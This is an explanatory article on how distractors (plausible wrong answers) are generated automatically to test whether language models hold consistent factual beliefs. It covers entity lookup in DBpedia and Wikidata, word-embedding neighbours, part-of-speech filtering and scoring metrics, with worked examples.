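# Automatically Generated Distractors for Testing Whether Language Models Hold Consistent Beliefs

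## What is a distractor, and why use one to test what a language model believes?

A distractor is a wrong but plausible answer that a test writer puts beside the answer being tested. Distractors come from multiple-choice exams. Researchers now also use them on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether an answer reflects something the model has stored or is only a guess. These tests need many wrong options, so a program usually has to generate them.

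In an example from *TrustScore* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a model is asked who built the first temple for God in Jerusalem and answers King Solomon. It then gets the same question with five options: Gopala III, a medieval king of Bengal; King Solomon; Mohammad Hatta, a twentieth-century Indonesian statesman; Alexander the Great; and "none of the above". If it picks Solomon, it gets the question again with other wrong names, for up to ten rounds. If it ever picks a different option, the test ends and its original answer counts as inconsistent. The test doesn't check whether the original answer is true, so a false answer would go through the same rounds.

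Zheng and colleagues treat this consistency as necessary for an answer to match what the model has stored. If a model switches from Solomon to Hatta, it had not firmly stored Solomon as the answer. But keeping Solomon does not prove that the model stored the fact, because the other names may just have been implausible.

### Why one answer is not enough

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write as

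$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The program produces an answer by picking a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. It follows the same procedure whether it produces a date that occurred a thousand times in the training text or one that is only formatted like a date.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Any one of these answers, taken alone, reads like a remembered fact. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guesses partly to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a pattern if it hasn't stored them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model that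 has only been pretrained to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong. They also attribute the guesses to scoring, because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score.

In this case, asking three times was enough. But a model that always picks the most probable token will repeat its first answer word for word, even if it was a guess, and Zheng and colleagues ran two of their three models this way. Unlike plain repetition, distractors change the situation in which the model has to answer.

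A single answer can also make a model look more ignorant than it is. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. They therefore pair each correct answer with each plausible incorrect one, and define the model's knowledge of the question as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

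### Questions without a book, and answers without a grade

All these questions are closed-book, so the model must answer without any supplied text or search. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the task to an exam for which the student has to memorise the material beforehand. Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its trained weights alone. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of open models called nanochat with and without a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Every version answered many more questions correctly with the passage, but the relative gain was smaller for larger models because they had memorised more.

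Researchers usually take the facts for such questions from a knowledge base, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A template turns the subject and relation into a sentence with the answer left out, called a cloze sentence, such as "The capital of France is". The model then continues the sentence.

Grading the continuation is difficult. Ammar Khodja, Ait Gueni Ssaid and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors*, point out that a model may well continue "The capital of France is" with "a city of contrasts", which is fluent and true but doesn't show whether the model has stored the name Paris. Many relations also have several correct objects. A model that completes "Germany shares a border with" with "Poland" is right, but its answer doesn't show whether it also knows that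 Germany borders Switzerland.

Automatic graders can mark correct answers as wrong, even when the answers are short and factual. Roberts and colleagues manually checked 150 answers that their program had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Twenty differed from the expected answer only in phrasing. For example, the program rejected "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" as the actress who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black* because its answer list contained only "Kate Mulgrew". Another twenty were correct but missing from the list, and seventeen were for questions that had no definite answer without further context. After excluding the unanswerable questions and allowing for the wrongly rejected answers, they put the model's accuracy at 57.8% and concluded that automatic marking makes closed-book models look much worse than they are.

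With distractors, the examiner no longer has to interpret free text. The examiner can compare the probabilities that the model gives to Paris, London and Berlin as continuations of the cloze sentence, which excludes "a city of contrasts" from the candidates. The examiner can also print the options and ask the model to choose, as in the Solomon case. Another option is to have a second language model do the grading. In Ammar Khodja and colleagues' comparison, this agreed with human judges slightly better than distractors did, but it cost more. Both that grader and the probability comparison require the correct answer in advance. A consistency test requires only the model's response, so it can also use questions for which nobody has a checked answer at hand.

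### The notion of belief behind the test

The consistency tests use a minimal definition of belief, in which a model believes an answer if it has a stable tendency to give that answer and to keep it when offered alternatives. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) builds on a similar idea from formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief. In that theory, a belief must stay probable when one takes into account the other claims that the believer does not reject. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but has not rejected "Oslo is in Sweden". The belief about Oslo is then more fragile, even though the two beliefs look equally strong when considered separately.

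Dies and colleagues measured this fragility in 12 models by reading probabilities from their internal activity, then argued with the models in conversation. Among beliefs with equal initial probability, the less stable ones changed more when challenged in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area. This is a reason to treat stability as separate from confidence in a single claim, although they did not use distractors to measure it. Whether such a disposition should be called a "belief" is disputed, but Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find the word useful for predicting what the most capable models do.

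### From student exams to probes of stored facts

Programs were generating distractors before there were language models to test. *Computer-Aided Generation of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Mitkov and Ha, 2003) describes a system that turned a linguistics textbook into exam questions. It took its distractors from WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning, or from similar phrases in the textbook. The distractors were meant to be close in meaning to the right answer. If the right answer is "syntax", the wrong ones should be "semantics" or "pragmatics" rather than "chemistry" or "football", which a student could rule out without having studied. An item took 1 minute 48 seconds on average with the program, compared with 6 minutes 55 seconds by hand. The time with the program includes human correction, which nearly all the usable items needed.

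Mitkov and Ha also tested whether distractors worked by giving 36 items to 45 students and comparing the top-scoring third with the bottom-scoring third. A good distractor draws more students from the weak group than from the strong one. In this small sample, 6 of the program's 65 distractors drew more strong students than weak ones, as did 10 of the 33 written by people. This method does not carry over easily to a language model, because testing a single model provides no weak and strong groups to compare. The examiner has to judge by other means whether a model that does not know the answer would be likely to choose an option.

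*Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, a survey by Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues (2024), describes later methods: programs that match the grammatical class of the answer, programs that look for words used in similar ways, and finally language models that write the options themselves. In one example, the question asks for the organs of the respiratory system, the answer is lungs, and the distractors are ovaries, intestines and kidneys.

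The second line of work began with the models. In 2019 Petroni and colleagues published LAMA, a set of facts rewritten as cloze sentences, to find out how much of a knowledge base a language model already contains. They counted a model as knowing the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it could fill the gap in "Dante was born in ____". They ranked the correct word against every other word in a shared vocabulary of about 21,000. This already compares the correct answer with wrong ones, though most of the wrong ones are words that nobody would take for a birthplace.

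Critics soon found that success on such sentences could overstate what a model knew. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) collects results on BERT, the strongest model in the LAMA study. BERT's accuracy fell sharply when testers added irrelevant statements or a negation, and it often changed its answer when they reworded the question. It could also guess some answers from superficial cues in the wording. LAMA remains in use. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) uses it to confirm that training on anonymised text keeps facts out of the weights. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.8%, against 40.3% for a matching model trained on ordinary text.

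Recent probes have replaced the open vocabulary with chosen distractors. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) counts a fact as known if the model rates the true sentence above versions with a different object of the same entity type (the class that a knowledge base assigns to a thing, such as City). Zheng and colleagues' test combines the automatic distractors used by exam writers with the closed-book setting of the probes, and uses the model's own response in place of the correct answer.

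### Three demands on a distractor

A distractor must be wrong, plausible to someone who does not know the answer, and similar enough in form to the other options that it does not stand out. *Knowledge-Driven Distractor Generation for Cloze-style Multiple Choice Questions* (2020) calls the first two requirements "reliability" and "plausibility". Zhang (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Multiple-Choice Questions*, adds that the option must be grammatical. Teachers' handbooks have long given the same advice. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, checked 31 rules against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. An online summary of their list, *Haladyna (2002)*, includes warnings against absurd options, options that do not fit the grammar of the question, and options that repeat its words.

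Implausible distractors let a model pick the right answer without knowing it. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes a question that asks for a European country, but its distractors, drawn at random from the answers to other questions, include no places. Even distractors of the right type can be too easy to reject. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) explains that a model can match a person with a Persian name to an Iranian city without having stored anything about that person, unless the other options are Iranian cities too. The Solomon question has the same weakness. Gopala III and Mohammad Hatta are people, as Solomon is, but a model needs only a loose association between Solomon and Jerusalem to reject them.

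The obvious fix is to choose distractors closer to the answer, but these are also more likely to be correct. If a question asks for a neighbour of Germany and the answer is Switzerland, the most tempting alternatives are Austria, France and Poland, which are all correct too. An option that was meant to be wrong but is in fact correct is called a true distractor, and a model that chooses it has made no mistake. Half-right answers are the hardest wrong options for models to reject. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, includes distractors that human question-writers marked in advance as "partially valid". When the test compared probabilities, models preferred these to the right answer about two-thirds of the time.

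Closeness can also reveal the answer through the wording. One of Mitkov and Ha's items asks what a prepositional phrase at the beginning of a sentence constitutes. The options are a modifier that accompanies a noun, an associated modifier, an introductory modifier and a misplaced modifier. All four come from the textbook and concern modifiers, but a reader who knows no grammar can connect "beginning" with "introductory". A giveaway is a feature like this, which lets a test-taker who doesn't know the tested answer pick it anyway.

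Changing one word of the response keeps the options parallel, but it does not guarantee that the distractor is false or reads naturally. Zheng and colleagues' prompt includes a sample question about who sings a pop song, with the answer "English rock band the Outfield". One distractor calls the group a Latin rock band, which is wrong and reads naturally. Another calls it an English power pop band, which many listeners would accept as true. The last calls it an "English melodic sensibility band", an odd phrase that a model could reject without having stored any fact about the song.

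## How are wrong answers built from entity lookup, embedding neighbours and part-of-speech filtering?

Zheng and colleagues build each distractor by replacing one word or name in the model's response. They prompt the model to answer in a full sentence, so the response to the temple question reads "King Solomon built the first temple for god in jerusalem", and a distractor is the same sentence with a different builder. A response that lasts all ten rounds is tested against up to thirty distractors, so the program needs many substitutes. It first selects which words in the response it may replace, then searches several sources for substitutes in a fixed order.

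### Which word the program replaces

The program begins by comparing the response with the question. Words that occur only in the response usually carry the answer, while words that occur in both mostly repeat the question. Changing "temple" to "palace" would produce a claim about a different building, which doesn't compete with Solomon as an answer. The program therefore sorts the words of the response into four levels:

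1. entities (people, places and other named things) that occur only in the response;
2. nouns and numbers that occur only in the response;
3. verbs and adjectives that occur only in the response, then entities that also occur in the question, then nouns and numbers that also occur in the question;
4. all other words.

The method uses only the first non-empty level. Within the third level, it moves to the next group only if it still has too few substitutes.

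One published example asks when Lionel Richie's "All Night Long" came out, and the response is "All night long came out in 1983". The song title also occurs in the question, so the first level is empty. The second level contains 1983, so the program replaces it with 1975, 1986 and 1999 to make the distractors and never reaches the verb "came".

Zhang's system, which writes reading-comprehension questions, uses a similar order: times first, then other numbers, people, places and organisations, and finally ordinary nouns, adjectives, verbs and adverbs. But it alters numbers by arithmetic. It may add or subtract one or two, or pick a value from a small range, so "by 2020" becomes "by 2019", "by 2021" or "by 2030". It also converts Friday to 5, subtracts one and converts the result back to Thursday. Zheng and colleagues' program instead treats 1983 as a word and looks for words that writers use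 in similar ways. Both methods give believable years, but arithmetic lets the test writer decide how far the wrong year is from the right one.

Neither the four levels nor any later step identifies which name answers the question. If a response contains several new names, the program may replace any of them. In the pop-song sample, for example, all the options name the Outfield, so a model could choose any of them and still name the right performers.

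### Entities of the same type

For a name, the program first uses DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia. A tool called DBpedia Spotlight finds names in the response, links each one to a DBpedia entry and retrieves the entry's types. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "Kobe", whose types might include Person, Athlete and BasketballPlayer. The program then searches for other entries that have all of these types, using SPARQL, a query language for such databases. If it finds too few, it lowers the number of types that must match. The search for Kobe would start with basketball players, might widen to other athletes, and could end with any person. Kobe is also a Japanese city, and if Spotlight linked the name to that entry, the program would offer places as substitutes for a basketball player.

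In the temple example, the lookup did return people. Gopala III and Alexander the Great were monarchs, like Solomon, while Mohammad Hatta was a vice-president. If DBpedia lists Solomon as royalty, the program must have relaxed the search before it found Hatta. The strictest search would still have admitted Gopala III, because the types describe what a person was but not when or where they lived. Even Alexander, the closest of the three to Solomon in time, was born more than two centuries after the Babylonians destroyed Solomon's temple.

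The sample questions in the prompt include a worse mismatch. One asks for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, and sets Mary Kom against William Randolph Hearst, Jesse Speight and Thurlow Weed. All three are Americans who held political office, which makes them reasonable matches by type, but they are men, so a model can reject them on gender alone.

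Types can also be too broad for the wording of a question. For a question about which state was returned to Spain after the Revolutionary War, the response is Florida and the distractors are Illinois, Louisiana and Lincolnshire. Louisiana is a strong distractor because Spain ruled it at the time. Lincolnshire, an English county, may have come from a relaxed search, or it may share with Florida a type such as "administrative region", which covers both counties and states. Either way, the program doesn't use the word "state" in the question, which would have ruled out Lincolnshire.

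Exam writers met the same difficulty with WordNet, the dictionary that Mitkov and Ha used. WordNet groups words under more general ones, so a program can use words that share a parent with the answer as wrong answers. Sun and Wang (2024) show how this can fail in *Constructing Cloze Questions Generatively*. In their example, the answer is "dog" and the sentence is about domestic animals. The parent of "dog" in WordNet is "canine", which also includes "wolf" and "fox", and these are not domestic.

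WordNet also sorts its entries into 45 broad categories, such as animal, food, person or body part. Sun and Wang examined the one-word distractors in SciQ, a set of science exam questions with human-written distractors, and found that about 94% shared the answer's category. This is a good reason for a program to stay within the category too, but it doesn't show how many words in a category would make good distractors. Only 26 of the categories are for nouns, and one of them holds every kind of person, so Gopala III would pass a category test as easily as a contemporary of Solomon.

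A strict filter also removes some good distractors. For a sentence about how many grams of blood the human body contains, the human writers offered muscle, bacteria and water, but only muscle is in the same category as blood. For a sentence about what bees tell each other by dancing, they offered honey, enemies and water as alternatives to the answer, food, but "enemies" is in a different category from food. Sun and Wang used the strict filter in their experiments, but they suggest that a program could keep such words and multiply their ranking score by a penalty between 0 and 1.

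Other exam writers have asked for more than a shared type. Alhazmi and colleagues describe a biology system that used concepts and relationships compiled by experts to find distractors that shared some properties with the correct answer but differed from it in at least one key relationship. That difference gives some reason to think the distractor is wrong, which a shared type alone does not. But experts have to build such a resource for each field, and it may still lack concepts that the questions need.

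### Neighbours in a word embedding

If DBpedia supplies too few names, or if the word to replace isn't a name, the program uses a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Zheng and colleagues use word2vec-google-news-300, which Google made from news text. It has three million entries, including phrases such as "lamb chops", and represents each with 300 numbers.

The program measures how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which it treats as arrows from a common starting point:

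$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. Suppose each word had only two numbers, with "chicken" at (3, 4), "beef" at (4, 3) and "treaty" at (4, −3). Each arrow has length 5. For chicken and beef, the top is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For chicken and treaty, the top is 3×4 − 4×3 = 0, so the cosine is 0. Doubling the numbers for beef to (8, 6) would leave its cosine with chicken at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on the arrows' directions.

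The search averages the vectors of the words it receives and compares the average with every entry in the vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues describe this step in almost the same words as the documentation of gensim, a widely used programming library for word embeddings. Gensim's search returns the ten nearest entries by default.

*Word Vectors Demo*, a teaching notebook from the University of Pittsburgh, runs such searches on the same Google News embedding. The nearest entry to "lamb" is "lambs", with a cosine of 0.74, followed by "lamb chops" and "sheep", with "veal" and "mutton" further down. The ten nearest entries to "pretty" include "Pretty" with a capital letter. "Veal" would make a good distractor for a question about a lamb dish, but "lambs" and "Pretty" would not work as wrong answers because they are only variants of the original words.

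Cosine similarity can't separate synonyms from plausible wrong answers. In the notebook, "couch" and "sofa" have a cosine of 0.83, and so do "husband" and "wife". If the response is "couch", the distractor "sofa" is also correct because it means the same thing, whereas if the response is "husband", "wife" is plausible and almost certainly wrong. A cut-off doesn't help either, because "America" and "USA" score only 0.50, less than "coffee" and "tea" at 0.56. A cut-off low enough to exclude "USA" would also exclude "tea".

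Word2vec adjusts the numbers representing a word according to the words that occur around it, so two words that occur in the same surroundings end up close together whatever they mean. In *Find positive and negative words in corpus using Word2Vec's most_similar* (Magen and jain, 2016), a discussion among gensim users, jain gives the example of restaurant reviews. Both praise and complaint fit the gap in "The food was __", and in jain's experience "bad" is almost always among the five nearest entries to "good". Synonyms and common misspellings also end up close to a word because people use them in the same kinds of sentences.

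Opposites often make excellent distractors. One of Zhang's questions has a long answer about how quickly "an experienced Internet user" can judge a web page, and a distractor that changes only "experienced" to "inexperienced". Zhang's system accepts neighbours with a cosine similarity between about 0.6 and 0.85 and identifies the opposites among them with WordNet or an online dictionary. It removes any candidate that contains the original word, such as "breaking news" for "news". It also removes candidates that begin like the original and differ from it by fewer than three letters, which catches misspellings such as "knowladge".

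Zhang then averages the cosine, a WordNet similarity score and a spelling score to get a value $x$ between 0 and 1, and ranks the candidates by $-x\log x$. This quantity is largest when $x$ is about 0.37. With natural logarithms, a candidate with an average of 0.6 gets 0.31, but one with 0.9 gets only 0.09, so near copies of the answer rank low.

Human judges found that 291 of 303 distractors from Zhang's system could mislead a reader who had not understood the article. However, the system's filters can miss near-synonyms of the correct answer. For the answer "their insights", the system offered "their perspectives", "their findings" and "their valuables". Zhang criticises "their valuables" because a reader can reject it without looking at the article. But "their perspectives" is surely also correct, since the question asks what is subject to egocentrism and errors of attribution. Zheng and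 colleagues mention none of Zhang's filters when describing their own embedding search, so it could offer "lambs" as a distractor for "lamb".

The usual way of repairing embeddings is wrong for choosing distractors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) adjusts a finished embedding so that synonyms move closer together and opposites move further apart. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) develops the idea by also taking account of where other words lie when it moves a pair. It tries to keep what the original embedding captured about meaning, as long as this doesn't conflict with the lists of synonyms and opposites. This helps a program that has to judge whether two words mean the same thing. But in such an embedding "sofa" would be even closer to "couch", and "bad" further from "good",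 so a program that took its distractors from the nearest neighbours would collect more distractors that are actually correct answers and fewer useful opposites. It would be better to leave the embedding as it is and use the list of synonyms to delete candidates.

Embedding neighbours are still in use. *LINGGYM* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can work out a missing word in a sentence from a little-documented language. Its 19,612 examples come from grammars of 18 languages, and each word has a gloss, a short label for its meaning and grammatical function. One distractor in each question is the word whose gloss is closest to the correct gloss without being identical. The paper measures closeness with Sentence-BERT, which turns a whole piece of text into a list of numbers and so can compare glosses that have several parts.

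Yang and colleagues add two more distractors to every question. One shares as much of its gloss as possible with the correct answer but has a different grammatical function, such as "walking" when the answer is "walked". The other is a random word from the same chapter of the grammar. Zheng and colleagues' program uses a weaker source only when a better one runs short, so one response may get thirty names from DBpedia while another gets only embedding neighbours. The difficulty of the test therefore depends partly on which source supplied the distractors.

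### Words with the same part-of-speech tag

If the program still has too few substitutes, it draws random words from the embedding's vocabulary as a last resort. Each must have the same part-of-speech tag as the word it replaces, such as noun or number. The tag doesn't capture meaning, so "a breaded chicken patty" could become "a breaded chicken treaty".

The program should rarely need random words, because an embedding search can return as many neighbours as the program requests for any word in its vocabulary. Random words are therefore likely to appear mainly when a word is missing from the vocabulary, as an unusual surname might be. Good distractors also matter most for such names, since the model is most likely to be guessing about obscure people.

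Exam writers had used part-of-speech tags before. The survey by Alhazmi and colleagues mentions a system for grammar tests that used the tag to turn the answer into other forms, such as different tenses of a verb. A wrong tense is a proper distractor in such a test because the student is being tested on grammar. Another system, for biology questions, combined tags with word frequency. The survey finds that distractors chosen by such features are often implausible, because the features don't capture how the words relate in meaning.

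Part-of-speech tags are more useful for rejecting candidates than for finding them. Sun and Wang collect candidates from WordNet and a language model, then put each one through a series of checks. One example sentence is about the first scientist to discover that leukemia comes from the rapid production of abnormal white blood cells. For "first", the tag check removes "elector" because it is a noun, the synonym check removes "inaugural", and "second" passes. For "white blood cells", the WordNet category check removes "mutations" because WordNet classes it as an event, and "red blood cells" passes.

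Zheng and colleagues use part-of-speech tags only to sort the response into levels and to draw random words. Their program does not check the tags of candidates from DBpedia or the embedding. This probably explains an odd distractor in a sample question about what is on a McChicken sandwich. The response is "a breaded chicken patty", and the distractor is "a Hot dog chicken patty". Hot dogs are food, so the type is reasonable, but a noun replaces the adjective "breaded". The capital letters in "Hot dog" and in another distractor, "a breaded Bacon", suggest that both terms are titles of DBpedia entries. A model could reject both distractors because their wording is unnatural.

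Sun and Wang use a further check that might have caught these. After replacing part of a longer answer, their program looks up the new phrase in Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts phrases in printed books, and keeps it only if the search returns a result. This removes phrases that nobody has written, but also some that are good but rare, which would be a serious loss for questions about obscure facts.

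### A response worked through by hand

A figure in the paper by Zheng and colleagues illustrates the test with a longer response. When asked which American won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2002, the model answers in a full sentence that names "Jimmy Carter, the 39th President of the United States" and repeats the prize and the year.

The program first looks for names that occur only in the response. It should find Jimmy Carter and the United States, but not the Nobel Peace Prize, which is already in the question. Because this first level is not empty, the program ignores everything else, including "39th" and "President". For Jimmy Carter, it would then go through the sources as follows. Gerald Ford and Donnel Carter come from the figure, and the other substitutes are invented for illustration.

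| Source | Possible substitutes | When the program uses it |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia entries with the same types, then with fewer matching types | Gerald Ford, other presidents, then other politicians | Always, if the name has a DBpedia entry |
| Embedding neighbours of the whole name | Bill Clinton | If there are still too few substitutes |
| Embedding neighbours of single words in the name | Donnel Carter | If there are still too few and the name has several words |
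| Random words with the same tag | Toyota | If there are still too few |

In this case the program would probably stop after the first source, because DBpedia contains many politicians. "Donnel Carter" looks like it came from the third source, which replaces the less common words of a name one at a time. This can produce names of people who don't exist. A model might reject such a name only because the name never appeared in its training text.

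The program would also replace the United States with other countries from DBpedia, so one distractor might read "Jimmy Carter, the 39th President of Canada, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2002". This sentence is false, but it still gives the right answer to the question. The figure contains a similar option, in which Carter is the 38th President. A model that picks it fails the test even though it has named the right man. Under the published procedure, the program shouldn't have changed "39th", because it had names to replace. Spotlight may have tagged the whole title as a name, or Zheng and colleagues may have written the figure by hand.

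Replacing only one item causes a further problem here. The figure's other two distractors are "Gerald Ford, the 39th President of the United States" and "Donnel Carter, the 39th President of the United States", each followed by the claim about the prize. Ford was the 38th president. A model that can identify Carter as the 39th can reject all three distractors without any knowledge of the Nobel Peace Prize. The test would then count the model's answer about the prize as stable, when it had tested only the model's knowledge of the order of the presidents. A response containing only the name would avoid this, but Zheng and colleagues ask for long sentences so that they have more text to work with.

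They replace one item at a time to keep each distractor's wording as close as possible to the response, so that the options can't be told apart by length or style. Sun and Wang, by contrast, allow several replacements in one distractor. If an answer has parts A and B, with substitutes C and D, the candidates are A with D, C with B, and C with D. Applied to the Carter sentence, this could produce "Gerald Ford, the 38th President of the United States", which is internally consistent, so only the prize would rule it out. Allowing several replacements would also make the response less conspicuous, because when each distractor changes a single item in a different place, the response shares the most words with all the other options.

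Even a single replacement can change the answer's form. Another sample question asks where the film *The Glass Castle* was shot. The response gives "Welch, West Virginia", while the distractors are London, Philadelphia and Budapest. DBpedia treats them all as places, but only the response names both a town and a state.

### Distractors for the response, with no answer key

The exam systems built by Zhang, Sun and Wang and by Yang and colleagues start from a correct answer, so they can look for alternatives that differ from it. Zheng and colleagues' program receives only the question and the model's response, so it builds its distractors around the response whether or not it is true.

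Suppose the model outputs that King David built the first temple. The program would replace David with other people of the same types. Solomon would be one of many thousands of candidates, so he would appear only by chance. The model would have to rank David above people like Gopala III and Mohammad Hatta, which is easy for any model that associates David with Jerusalem. The test would probably never compare David with Solomon, although that comparison would reveal the most about what the model has stored.

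Embedding neighbours, by contrast, stay close to the response. If the model had dated "All Night Long" to 1986, the nearest entries would probably include other years of the 1980s, and the correct year, 1983, might well be among them. A wrong response that is nearly right is therefore more likely to produce the correct answer as a distractor than one that is far off. In this test a distractor can be true whenever the response is false, whereas in an exam question with only one correct answer it can be true only if it rewords that answer. Without an answer key, the program can't remove true distractors.

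The distractors in the question about the Rajya Sabha make a false answer easy to choose. Zheng and colleagues' prompt gives Mary Kom as the right choice, but the first woman nominated to that house was the dancer Rukmini Devi Arundale, in 1952. Her name is not among the options, so the correct choice is "none of above". A model whose only information about Kom was that she is an Indian woman would still choose her over three American men, with as much confidence as if the answer were true.

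## Which entities from a knowledge base make the hardest wrong answers?

The hardest wrong answers are usually those to which the tested model assigns the highest probability. Ammar Khodja and colleagues found this by comparing four ways of choosing distractors from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. The weakest of the four picks random entities of the right type, and Zheng and colleagues' DBpedia lookup is closest to that method.

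### What counts as a distractor

Let $B$ be the set of triples in the knowledge base and $(s,r,o)$ the fact under test. Every entity has one or more types, and one or more labels, which are the names people use for it. Another entity $o^*$ is a distractor for $o$ if it meets three conditions:

- $(s,r,o^*)\notin B$, so the knowledge base doesn't list $o^*$ as a correct answer;
- $o^*$ and $o$ have at least one type in common;
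- $o^*$ and $o$ have no label in common.

The first condition excludes distractors that are true. For the second, Ammar Khodja and colleagues use only the types that Wikidata states directly. If they also used broader classes, any two entities would match, since everything in Wikidata is an "entity". The third excludes the Texan city of Paris as a distractor for the French one, because the continuation "Paris" could refer to either.

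They also assume that $B$ is complete, so any triple missing from it is false. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023) make the same assumption in *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* and list it as a limitation, because knowledge bases often lack true facts.

### How to score one fact

The plausibility of an answer is the total probability that the model gives to its labels as continuations of a cloze sentence $c$:

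$$\mathrm{Pl}(o\mid c)=\sum_{\lambda\in\Lambda(o)}\Pr(\lambda+\text{end}\mid c).$$

Here $\Lambda(o)$ is the set of labels of $o$, and "end" marks the end of the text. Without this marker, the probability of "Guinea" would also include that of "Guinea-Bissau".

The examiner then compares the plausibility of the correct answer with that of $n$ distractors $o_1^*,\dots,o_n^*$. Avg@n is the share of distractors that the correct answer beats. Min@n is 1 if it beats all of them and 0 otherwise:

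$$\text{Avg@}n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\mathrm{Pl}(o\mid c)>\mathrm{Pl}(o_i^*\mid c)\big],\qquad \text{Min@}n=\min_{i}\ \mathbf 1\big[\mathrm{Pl}(o\mid c)>\mathrm{Pl}(o_i^*\mid c)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If a fact has several cloze sentences, the examiner averages the results.

One example, with invented probabilities, is the fact (Kazakhstan, capital, Astana). Astana was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, so it has two labels. Almaty, the capital until 1997, also has an older name, Alma-Ata.

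| City | "The capital of Kazakhstan is" | "Kazakhstan's government sits in" |
|---|---|---|
| Astana + Nur-Sultan (correct) | 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Almaty + Alma-Ata | 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38 | 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25 |
| Shymkent | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Karaganda | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With the first sentence, the correct answer beats all three distractors, so Min@3 and Avg@3 are both 1. It wins only because of the sum over labels, since "Almaty" alone is more probable than "Astana" alone. With the second sentence, the correct answer loses to Almaty, so Min@3 is 0 and Avg@3 is 2/3. Averaged over both sentences, Min@3 is 0.5 and Avg@3 is about 0.83.

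A model that ranked the four cities at random would put Astana first a quarter of the time. Random ranking gives an expected Min@n of $1/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ entities is equally likely to come first. Expected Avg@n is 0.5 for any $n$, because the correct answer ranks above each distractor half the time. With 100 distractors, chance is about 1% for Min@n but still 50% for Avg@n. These chance levels apply only if the examiner chooses the distractors without looking at the model's probabilities.

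### Four ways to search Wikidata

The simplest strategy draws random entities that share a type with the answer.

The second, Sem, looks for entities with similar entries in Wikidata. It describes each entity by a list of features: the entity itself, its relations, the objects of those relations, and each pair of relation and object. It weights these features by TF-IDF, a scheme from document search that gives more weight to features few entities have. It then turns the weighted features into a vector and picks as distractors the entities with the highest cosine similarity to the answer. This measure uses recorded facts, whereas a word embedding depends on how people use the names in text.

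The third strategy, Temp+Sem, starts with answers that used to be correct, such as past presidents for a question about the current one. It then fills the remaining places with the results of Sem.

The last strategy tries to find the wrong entities with the highest plausibility for the tested model. An exact search would have to explore a huge number of possible continuations, so Ammar Khodja and colleagues approximate it with a beam search, which extends several partial continuations one token at a time and keeps only the $n$ most probable. They call this strategy ApprOpt. A grammar restricts the search to tokens that can still lead to a label of the correct answer or of a valid distractor. For example, after "The capital of France is", the search may continue towards "London" but not towards "a city of contrasts". The search sometimes returns fewer than $n$ distractors because the same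 label can be split into tokens in two ways and take up two places.

For the triple (USA, president, Donald Trump), the four strategies gave these distractors, among others:

| Strategy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Random | Hugo Heermann, Joseph Siffert, Lucien Carr |
| Sem | Barron Trump, Ivanka Trump, Joe Biden |
| Temp+Sem | Barack Obama, George W. Bush, Bill Clinton |
| ApprOpt, for the model Pythia-12B | Barack Obama, John F. Kennedy, Kim Jong-un, Michael Phelps |

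Sem ranks Trump's family first, probably because their entries and his refer to each other, and few other entries have those features. Relatives are similar to the answer in general, but hardly anyone would mistake Barron Trump for the president. Sem's similarity measure doesn't account for which relation the question is about. ApprOpt does, because it uses the model's probabilities after the actual cloze sentence, though it can also return implausible answers, such as a swimmer.

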